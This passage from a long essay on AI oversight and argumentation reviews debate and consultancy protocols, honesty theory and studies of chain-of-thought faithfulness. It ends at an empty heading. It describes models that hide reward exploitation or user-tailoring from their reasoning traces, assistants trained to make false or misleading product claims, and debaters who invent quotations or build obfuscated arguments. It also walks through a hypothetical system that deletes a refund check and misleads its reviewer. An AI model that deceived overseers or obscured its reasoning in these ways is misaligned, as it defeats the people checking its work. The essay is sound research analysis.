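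The quality of an argument doesn't depend on the sincerity of the arguer. A speaker may offer a good argument that she wrongly thinks is bad, or sincerely believe a bad one. So a judge who can't tell what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything, can still assess its argument.

Another of their examples shows where this stops working. Sara wants to convince Michael of a claim. She has a good argument for it whose premises she accepts, but she also has a stronger argument against it, which she keeps to herself. Michael could check every premise and find nothing wrong. If Sara had given him a valid proof from true premises, her silence wouldn't matter, because nothing she left out could make the conclusion false. But her argument only makes the conclusion likely, and further evidence can overturn it. For arguments of this kind, Dalla Rosa and Mancini require a sincere speaker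 to weigh all the evidence she is aware of, including the arguments on the other side. Most arguments about whether a patch is safe or a medicine works also make their conclusions only likely.

### What advocates owe

Many debate experiments, including that of Arnesen and colleagues, assign debaters their sides, although the original design did not. Courts have long asked something similar of lawyers, so the legal profession's rules may show what can substitute for sincerity.

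Jean Goodwin's *Norms of Advocacy*, an essay first presented in 2013, draws such rules from the ethics codes of American lawyers and public relations professionals. Advocates owe their client zeal. To their audience, and to the system of communication that gives them a hearing, they owe several other things:

- They must be open about the fact that they are advocates.
- They must not bribe or intimidate witnesses, reviewers, jurors or anyone else with an independent part to play.
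- They must not say what they know to be false.
- They must have some support for what they say that isn't frivolous.

Sincerity is not on the list. Under the American Bar Association's rules, a lawyer may present evidence that she reasonably believes, but doesn't know, to be false. She may not personally vouch for her client.

Goodwin argues that an audience can learn a lot from such a speaker if it discounts what she says. A topic that a zealous advocate leaves out probably doesn't help her, and the evidence she presents is the best she has. Two opposed advocates show the audience how much anyone can say for each side without falsehood or frivolity. The used-car buyer reasoned in much the same way about what sellers withhold, and her reasoning also depended on a ban on forgery.

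AI debaters have so far had more freedom than lawyers. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debater Bob once invented quotations from Alice's solution, which a lawyer could not knowingly do in court. Cameron writes in *Commentator's Response to J. Goodwin 'Norms of Advocacy'* that a judge in court does not have to discount advocates' claims entirely on her own, because law, procedural rules and professional ethics constrain what advocates say, and her training helps her with the rest. Debate designers have to supply substitutes for these safeguards, such as a program that checks every quotation against its source.

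Lawyers' rules allow an advocate to argue only one side because someone else is expected to present the other. If no opposing lawyer is present, the advocate must tell the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt her client. In consultancy, a consultant that argues alone for an assigned answer and leaves out the evidence against it would break this rule.

### Honesty depends on the activity

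*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) offers a general account of honesty that would explain why the same silence is acceptable in one setting and not in another. On this account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of whatever they are doing together, and dishonest to the extent that it gives reasons for distrust.

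Their test case is bluffing in poker, which they take from earlier work by Howard and Laskowski. A bluff is dishonest as an assertion about one's cards but not as a move in poker, because players trust one another to follow the rules and the rules allow bluffing. Stacking the deck would be dishonest because it betrays the trust that the game relies on. Similarly, a lawyer who doesn't mention facts in court that hurt her client is not being dishonest as a lawyer, though the same silence might be dishonest elsewhere.

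Nejati-Mehr and colleagues equate honesty in conversations meant to share information with following Grice's whole cooperative principle, not only the maxim of quality. In an old story, Saint Athanasius is rowing on a river when his persecutors, who do not recognise him, ask where Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows past. His answer satisfies the maxim of quality, because it is true and he has every reason to believe it, but it misleads them.

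They also add their own maxim, Consideration. A speaker should not assert something if she has reason to think her listener would not rely on it if he knew her evidence, given what is at stake for him. A weather report may be enough to tell a friend he can leave his umbrella at home, but not to tell him it is safe to go on a dangerous hike. By this standard, a system that has only skimmed the payment software should not tell the reviewer flatly that another file checks refunds, even if it has good reason to think so.

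The same words can also be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. Moritz tells two friends, Kin and Bella, to meet him at 16:15, because Bella is always 15 minutes late. Kin knows the plan and understands that he means 16:30, so Moritz is honest with Kin and dishonest with Bella. Similarly, when a debater argues an assigned side, a judge who knows this is not deceived about what the debater is doing, but a user who comes across the speech and takes it for advice is deceived.

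This makes it difficult to train AI systems to be honest. If the norms depend on the speaker's role, someone has to specify that role, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues find no agreement on what it is. OpenAI envisions an agentic tool, while Anthropic wants its model Claude to be something like a brilliant friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge. Users treat the same systems as research assistants, therapists and romantic partners. A therapist may decline to give an opinion where a friend would be expected to give one, so a system without a settled role has no settled standard to meet.

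An oversight protocol has an advantage here, since its designers can state the role and the purpose of the exchange. But the role ends when the exchange does, and the same model can fill other roles. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, used one model as both solver and bluffing critic. Experiments, rather than a philosophical account of roles, must determine whether a model that learns to bluff in one role also bluffs outside it.

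Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also think that honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. We rely on an alarm clock but don't feel betrayed when it fails. A safety case that treats an AI system purely as a tool should therefore address its reliability, not its honesty. An overseer can use a reliably accurate report of what caused an answer without deciding whether "honest" is the right word for the system that wrote it.

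### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If AI systems were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs, overseers would have less need to forbid insincerity. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are less persuasive in that case, using questions with no agreed answer.

The researchers first measured what four models believed. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to each model five times, took its most frequent answer as its belief, and then reworded the questions. They discarded any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. One question asks whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has. The models then debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each of about 200 words, and a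 weaker model judged. In the debates where both sides spoke at once, every model argued both sides of every question.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The advantage varied between models, and in debates where the speakers took turns, it was fairly small for OpenAI's o3, which was the strongest debater overall and led Claude Sonnet 4 by about 100 points. The two were nearly equal when each argued only for its own beliefs, so most of the gap must have come from debates in which Claude argued against its beliefs.

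However, another model rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, though slightly more aggressive. It compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, without knowing which side the debater believed. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to AI.

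The advantage in persuasiveness may have little to do with sincerity. The judge was also a language model, and it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. On a question like the one about the trainer, the debaters and the judge probably all agree, which would make the side a debater believes easier to defend. Having every model argue both sides makes the ranking of the models fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of believing a position from the effect of having the easier one. The experiment also can't show whether sincere arguments lead a judge to the truth, because its questions have no right answers. It is therefore weak evidence that arguing insincerely makes a debater less persuasive.

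The models also often gave up their beliefs and took the judge's side when they could choose a side and were told that the judge leaned the other way.

### Does a reasoning trace report what produced the answer?

Reasoning traces interest overseers largely because they look like records of how a system reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used such traces, about 22% relied on them as an account of the model's reasoning. They call a trace faithful if it identifies the factors that causally influenced the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. A faithful trace need not list every computation, but it must meet four conditions.

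- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated steps and not from something else.
- Completeness: the trace leaves out nothing critical.
- Soundness: the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this less strictly, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

Faithfulness requires more than sincerity. An analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It need not have been deceitful, because a system may have no access to how it works, in which case it could sincerely give a false report of itself.

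To measure faithfulness, researchers often ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C." They select the cases where the hint changed the answer, then count the traces in which the model reports the hint's influence. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version that uses only wrong hints, and only on questions the model otherwise gets right. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

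The best-known study of this kind came from Anthropic in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. For many kinds of hint the rate was below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises two further results from it. Training the models to get answers right made their traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring did not mention doing so in their traces, even though nobody had trained them to hide it. Anthropic concluded that reading traces can catch bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

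Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests may overstate the problem. A trace that omits a hint can still report other steps that mattered. But in one case they describe, a model invented the steps. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, it worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would produce 4, then presented the result as a derivation.

Newer work tests influences that an AI agent might meet in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, while also giving them information about which way the user leaned. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary or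 raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The answers followed the user's leaning 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the information was presented.

In every model, traces more often included an admission that the answer was tailored when the preference appeared in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Admissions were also more common in every model when the preference was stated outright than when the model had to infer it. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. A second model that scored the same traces reproduced the main findings but counted more admissions.

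Asking for better disclosure did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and to say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because the models more often followed preferences from the user's message without saying so.

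They also tested how much a trace helps an overseer who can already see the question and the answer. A monitoring model scored each transcript for signs of tailoring. It reached 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the trace added at most 0.02, and it made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the traces but still did worse overall.

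There is less public measurement of the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggested its reasoning traces were less faithful in some scenarios than those of a previous-generation model. Models may also deliberately reshape or obscure their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

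Traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to report their steps faithfully when they can't solve a problem without writing them out, and that on other problems they may go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of a trace to the difficulty of the task. If so, an overseer can rely more on the trace of a long proof than on that of a quick judgment. A model doesn't need to work through any steps to decide to agree with the user, which may be why so many traces don't mention that decision.

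Overseers can also test a trace instead of trusting it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in the trace and checking whether the answer changes as the trace implies. If the trace gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, the overseer raises the applicant's income and runs the model again. Developers could also train models to pass such tests. However, the test starts from the factors in the trace, so it will miss one that was left out, such as the applicant's postcode, unless somebody thinks to vary it.

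### When checking can replace sincerity

Sincerity doesn't matter when the judge can check a complete proof for herself, because what the speaker believes or leaves out can't affect the conclusion. For other arguments the judge can check, whether sincerity matters depends on the scheme and on what she wants to know.

| Scheme | What the judge can check without sincerity | What checking leaves open |
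|---|---|---|
| Debate | The claims that the debaters dispute | Whether the opponent knows what is missing and will say so |
| Answer and critic | The fault that the critic names | Faults that the critic does not mention |
| Consultancy | The consultant's premises | Any evidence that the consultant withholds |
| Requested justification | Whether the reason supports the answer | Whether that reason moved the system |
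| Reasoning trace | Whether the steps lead to the answer | Whether the steps produced the answer |

Debate has the strongest case for not needing sincerity. Michael would have been safe from Sara if someone who knew her stronger argument had wanted to tell him about it. In the answer-and-critic setup, the critic can point out what the answer leaves out, but nobody does the same for the critic or for a consultant.

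A judge who reads a trace as a proof does not need it to be sincere either. Anyone who follows the trigonometry line by line can see that the steps do not lead to 4. But a strict checker would also reject some traces that reach the correct answer, because models sometimes make a mistake in the trace and correct it silently. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without comment and gets the right total.

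But overseers often read traces and ask for explanations to find out what a system is trying to do, and they can't learn that by verifying the steps. Every step may be valid even if the system is trying to please the user or pass a test. The reviewer can approve the deletion of the refund check without knowing why the system deleted it. Before she lets the system work on the next patch alone, she would do better to give it a failing check that has no duplicate and see whether it deletes that one too.

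## Saying enough, to the point and clearly

The reviewer asked about the refund check only because she happened to notice it was gone. For most of the 6,000 lines she has only the system's summary, and she draws conclusions from what it leaves out. If the summary mentions no change to how the software stores card numbers, she assumes there isn't one. If three pages describe new tests, she assumes there was a lot of testing to describe. If the summary says the patch "may affect some older accounts", she assumes the system doesn't know which accounts.

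Listeners rely on a speaker to follow Grice's maxims of quantity, relation and manner when they take silence on a point as a sign that nothing important is there, length as a sign of substance, and a vague phrase as a sign that the speaker has nothing more precise to offer.

How much the reviewer can learn from silence depends on how reliably the system reports problems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one patch in five has a serious side effect. If the system reports such effects 95% of the time and never makes one up, its silence lowers the chance of a side effect from 20% to about 1%. If it reports them half the time, silence lowers the chance only to 11%. If it never reports them, the chance stays at 20%.

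The reviewer would struggle to treat every omission as bad news, as the used-car buyer did, because she has no list of everything a complete summary would mention. The buyer knew that every car has a service record, so she noticed when a seller didn't show one.

### When the speaker means well

A system can break these norms without trying to mislead anyone. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied teams of models that had a common goal but different information. Three "directors" each saw one side of a structure made of toy blocks. A "builder" saw none of these views and had to build the structure from the directors' messages, one block at a time, over twenty turns.

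A single builder that could see all three views and received three suggested legal moves each turn finished over 90% of the structure. Progress fell sharply when directors had to give the instructions, even if every model could see every view. When the views were private, teams typically completed only another 6% to 8% of the structure, and some undid correct work.

The researchers predicted that different breaches would cause different errors. A false or irrelevant instruction gives the builder nothing useful to do, so the move should fail. A padded or ambiguous one still contains the right instruction, so the builder may make a legal but wrong move. The results partly support this prediction.

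| Maxim | How directors broke it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | They got a block's colour, size or layer wrong. | Moves failed more often. |
| Relation | They asked for changes to a wall that was already finished. | Moves failed more often, even with the stronger builder. |
| Quantity | They wrote long messages. | The weaker builder failed more and made more mistakes, but the stronger one showed no clear effect. |
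| Manner | They gave two instructions at once. | It made almost no difference. |

A capable listener can therefore recover from some padding and ambiguity. But VanderHoeven and colleagues used message length to measure breaches of quantity, which tests for excess and not for omission. Even a capable listener can't pick out information that the message doesn't contain.

Prompting the builder to consider whether each message fitted Grice's maxims helped only in some conditions. With the weaker directors, the prompt raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points when the builder could also test instructions with a tool that estimated how much each would advance the structure. Without the tool, the same prompt produced no progress. Access to the tool helped more consistently than the prompt did.

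### Misleading without lying

A system with something to gain could exploit the reviewer's assumptions without saying anything false. It could leave the deleted check out of its summary. It could mention that it had added two checks on refunds, so that she would think refunds were safer. If she asked about the deletion, it could explain at length how refunds work. Or it could list 300 changes and put the deletion at number 214.

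Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) sorted this kind of behaviour into four main forms in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The examples below come from GPT-4o-mini, and the last column gives the maxim each form most clearly breaks.

| Form | Example | Maxim |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." | Quantity: many words, little information |
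| Paltering, or misleading with true statements | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of its high risks | Quantity: the important part is missing |
| Weasel words | "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." | Manner: nothing definite to check |
| Unverified claims | "Our drone delivery system enables significant reductions in delivery time." | Quality: no evidence |

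Liang and colleagues used a small Llama 3 model as a shopping assistant. It had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Here, the training aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

Before training, the assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 21% of cases where the table had no information about the feature, and in 12% of cases where the table showed that the product lacked it. After training, these figures rose to 85% and 68%. The researchers also estimated what the assistant believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims no longer reflected its beliefs, though it had not become much more confused about the products.

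Those claims were false or baseless, but training also made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Asking models to reason step by step before they answered led to more empty rhetoric and paltering. On political questions, weasel words were the most common form. The models are now old, and the two that went through this training were small, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. The incentive remains wherever a listener rewards an answer that pleases her and nobody tells her what it left out.

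A judge could try to penalise these habits herself, but people barely agree on when they occur. When Liang and colleagues asked participants to label examples, agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule against false quotations is much easier to enforce than a rule against empty rhetoric.

An excess of factual claims can also persuade. Hackenburg and co-authors found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that chatbots shifted people's political views more when they packed their messages with factual claims. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A reader who can't check twenty claims may still be impressed by their number, and an opponent may not have room to answer them all, especially under a word limit.

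Opponents also have little reason to correct a misleading impression that doesn't affect who wins. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is to blame. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also comes away blaming maintenance, which nobody debated.

### What an opponent can repair

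When a speaker says too little about the question under debate or wanders off it, an opponent can do a lot to correct this. If Alice praises the fund's returns, Bob can mention the risks if he knows about them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how they tried to make such corrections work in debates between people about physics problems. Their judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard for them to judge unaided.

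The dishonest debaters soon found ways around the rules, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

- **Evasion.** Debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of their case. Under the new rules, each side had to state a set of claims, and the next round had to be about one particular objection to one of them.
- **Misleading implications.** Every claim was true but together they suggested something false, so the honest debater had no single claim to attack. The researchers added a question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything said so far, and the honest debater could move the debate there.
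- **Repetition.** A debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ended. The researchers made debaters pay a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next.
- **Ambiguity.** Debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the speaker.

These rules keep debaters from benefiting from evasion and the other tactics, even if they don't care about being relevant or clear. But the rules all rely on the honest debater knowing what is wrong with an argument, and the dishonest debaters then found a strategy that prevents this.

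### A flaw that nobody can find

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could win because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose instead that Alice claims a certain 617-digit number has no factors apart from 1 and itself. A quick test shows that it does have other factors, without revealing them. Alice says it has no such factors below some point and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the number is well chosen.

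This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F, that the patch never charges a customer twice. Bob has seen a lot of code like this and is sure that F is false, but he can't produce a case where it goes wrong. Alice picks some claim A that neither of them knows to be true or false, with even odds, such as "the bank resends failed payments within a minute". She then asserts two things:

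1. A.
2. If A, then F.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So statement 2 is false if A is true, and statement 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing about the bank. Alice then defends each statement in the same way, using two more toss-up claims, B and C.

| Alice's claim | When it is false |
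|---|---|
| If B, then A. | A is false and B is true. |
| If (if B, then A), then A. | A is false and B is false. |
| If C, then (if A, then F). | A is true and C is true. |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F). | A is true and C is false. |

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, with still only one of them false. The judge would have to check about 970 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

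The debaters did much the same in ordinary language. They picked a supporting claim that an honest debater might make, one that was probably true if their answer was right and about as likely to be true as false if it was wrong. They argued for that claim, then repeated the process. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that they could prove anything. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

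The judge can't simply rule against debaters who do this, because a long honest argument looks the same to her. In both cases, Alice says every step is very likely right, and Bob says there is a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where. If the judge believes Bob, he can defeat any long true argument by saying this, but if she believes Alice, false arguments win if they are long enough. In one honest argument about icebergs, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about individual steps to safely side with the honest debater.

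The norms in this section don't help much either. Each of the 1,024 claims can be short, relevant and clear. Alice can be close to sincere about each one, since it has a better than 99.9% chance of being true. She is insincere about the conclusion, but she isn't hiding where the flaw is, because she doesn't know.

Making Alice write out the whole argument so that somebody can check every step often won't fix this. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version they can check is too long to write out. An experienced physicist has a milder form of the same difficulty. She may be justifiably sure of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, yet be unable to justify it to a layperson step by step.

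It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would come up between AI systems. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes grants that her recipe may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

### Making Alice find the mistake

Alice wins with an obfuscated argument because Bob has to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) shift the burden to Alice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The paper was revised in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem, and in that version the debate runs as follows.

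1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw made with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they hang together. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
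4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the main claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if there is a gap in the direction she named and loses if it goes the other way. Bob gains whatever she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice then gains or loses depending on how far Bob's probability was from the truth, and in which direction.

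Bob says that F is certainly false, that exactly one of Alice's four claims about the patch is false, and that each claim has a 75% chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she says that 75% is too low for one of the claims, she has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, which averages to zero. She does no better by saying that 75% is too high. Bob has held off her argument by being honest that he can't find its flaw.

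If Bob lies about a true claim, Alice can catch him. Either he keeps lying until a person judges the final subclaim, or he starts telling the truth partway down and his probabilities become inconsistent. The stakes rise each round so that Alice gains more when she catches him than she lost in earlier rounds.

### What this rules out

The protocol works only if Alice can give a stable argument, one that doesn't collapse when each part is slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the main claim must have at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

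Alice's earlier list of 66 supporting papers out of 99 was fairly stable. To overturn her claim for certain, Bob would have to give each paper about a one-in-four chance of being false, so ρ is about 4. But if her argument were a proof with 66 necessary steps, ρ would be 66. Bob could deny the conclusion altogether while giving each step a 98.5% chance of being right. Even if the proof were perfect, Alice could then show only that he was wrong by 1.5 percentage points on whichever step she chose.

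So the protocol tends to reject long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold, whether they are sound or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, since stability affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe it is. Without a stable argument, Alice can't expect to win, whether her claim is true or false. For mathematical claims, they suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check.

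For the payment patch, a stable argument would be a large set of tests. Bob might doubt any one of them, but together they would show that the code works. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. Forty tests would count as fewer than forty independent pieces of evidence if they all used the same simulated bank. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often there is enough independent evidence and whether a judge could tell.

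Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples. She had asked for a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed with her that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

The protocol also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. If Alice knew which of her four claims was false, she could gain 0.25 every time by picking one of the other three and saying that 75% was too low. In reply to a commenter, Irving wrote that the two should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see either Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. The protocol can therefore handle a flaw that neither debater can find, but it still needs some way to stop Alice from hiding one she knows about.

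Even under these conditions, the result concerns average rewards in training. It doesn't guarantee that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate, so it is little help to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a single patch. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as each round has few subclaims. It doesn't give a way to train him, because constructing him requires the right answers.

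In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one. They used small Llama models on questions about long passages, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate his probabilities stayed near one half even though he had access to the passage. Alice hardly changed. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They never tested arguments with hidden flaws because the models failed to learn even the ordinary game.

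One problem was that Alice's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the training didn't directly reward her for staying relevant. Guan and Hou suggest making her choose from fixed types of subclaim, such as a quotation from the passage or a statement that one claim contradicts another.

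## Shared meanings, commitments and concessions

When the system told the reviewer that its patch fixed the double-charging bug and changed nothing else, it may have meant that customers would notice no other difference. She took it to mean that the rest of the code was the same as before. The sentence was brief, clear, relevant and, in the system's sense, true, but it misled her because they understood "changed" differently.

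In a critical discussion, the parties establish common ground in the opening stage, before they start to argue. They need words they use in the same way, facts that neither disputes, and a way to settle the points they disagree on.

### How much common ground an argument needs

Even a trivial argument relies on a lot of agreement. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) describes two people planning a shopping trip. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other worries that the ice cream will melt. They can settle this because both know the streets and neither wants rotten fish or melted ice cream, though neither needs to say so. People who argue must also agree on how to settle disputes. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they look it up in the record book.

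Fogelin calls a disagreement deep if it comes from a clash of underlying principles. Two people may agree about when a foetus's heartbeat begins and about the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a foetus is a person. Each view belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living. Fogelin thinks that no rational procedure can resolve a disagreement like this, because the two sides share nothing that would give their reasons force. He quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." This is worrying for an overseer, because a capable AI system may be much better at persuasion than she is at resisting it.

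Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, replies that arguers need no shared beliefs about their topic. If they disagree about a background belief, they can argue about that too. A fan can question even the record book if he or she has found errors in other books from the same publisher. An expert arguing with a layperson can supply the missing facts as they talk.

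According to Phillips, arguers do need some basic vocabulary in common and the ability to find the point on which they really differ. In one example, James denies that God exists and Aretha affirms it, but James means a creator of the universe, while Aretha means a spirit that unifies it. Both believe in the spirit and neither believes in the creator, so they will argue in vain until one of them notices that they mean different things by "God". Arguers also need procedural commitments. They must be willing to examine any belief the other side challenges, respond rationally to evidence, let each other speak, and communicate sincerely and openly.

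This reply is more reassuring about people than about AI systems, because it replaces the need for shared beliefs with a need for shared norms. The expert's method, for example, works only if the layperson can trust the facts the expert supplies.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, reads Fogelin as claiming that arguing gets harder as people have less common ground, until it becomes impossible in practice. She also discusses a reply by the philosopher Richard Feldman, who says that people can resolve even a deep disagreement by suspending judgment when the evidence is balanced. Henderson objects that this ends the disagreement but leaves the issue open. The shop, for instance, still has to decide whether to install the patch. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, is more hopeful and discusses cases, mostly from Wittgenstein, in which reason helps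 to resolve deep disagreements.

Having a judge makes the problem easier in one way, because AI debaters need not accept each other's premises if each can argue from premises that the judge accepts. Henderson mentions Manfred Kraus's proposal to revive a similar practice of the ancient Greek sophists, who set opposing cases side by side for an audience even when the two sides had little in common.

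Most disputes about a payment patch are not deep in Fogelin's sense. The judge and the system can both accept that a refund larger than the original payment is a fault, and they can use a set of tests to settle the dispute, provided that the system cannot edit the tests. Disputes about whether some advice is harmful, or whether a risk is worth taking, are more likely to leave them with no shared test.

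### Whether people and models share enough

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, warn against treating language models as arguers who share a common ground of knowledge with people. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether models understand anything. But they argue that models, if they construct meaning at all, do so in a fundamentally different way from humans.

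Musi and colleagues illustrate this with two questions they put to ChatGPT in April 2025. When a child asked how to convince his parents that he needed a new smartphone, ChatGPT gave him a plan for persuading them. When asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it discussed the child's age, maturity and family finances. They say that a reasonable arguer would have raised the child's age and maturity in the first case too. ChatGPT also never asked why he wanted the phone, so it skipped the opening stage.

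They propose "reasonable parrots", models that question people's reasoning instead of giving them conclusions. In their prototype, one model plays four parrots with different jobs, such as challenging starting points or pointing out fallacies. When a child says that all his friends have new phones, a parrot asks whether fitting in is really his best argument. But the prototype makes their example weaker evidence of a deep difference, because ChatGPT asked the right questions once a prompt told it to. This suggests that it had a bad default, not that it was unable to ask.

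In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) sets out more general arguments on both sides. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar argument about language models, using an imagined octopus that learns to imitate messages without knowing what they refer to.

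Reto Gubelmann replies that words get their meaning from how a community uses them rather than from a link between each word and a thing. The norms of that use leave traces in the text that models train on, so a model can learn them. Gvoždiak doubts that theories descended from Grice can simply be applied to language models, because their assumptions about human speakers are a poor fit for a system that predicts text. He also thinks users often have to supply context that a human partner would already have.

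An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but she needs the system to apply words such as "safe", "tested" and "unchanged" to the same cases as she does. If Gubelmann is right, they will mostly agree on ordinary cases, because the training text contains so many of them. They are more likely to differ on unusual ones, such as whether "tested" covers a payment that the system ran only against a simulated bank. The overseer can ask, but only if it occurs to her that the word might be a problem, and the answer helps only if the system keeps using the word that way.

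### Keeping a record of commitments

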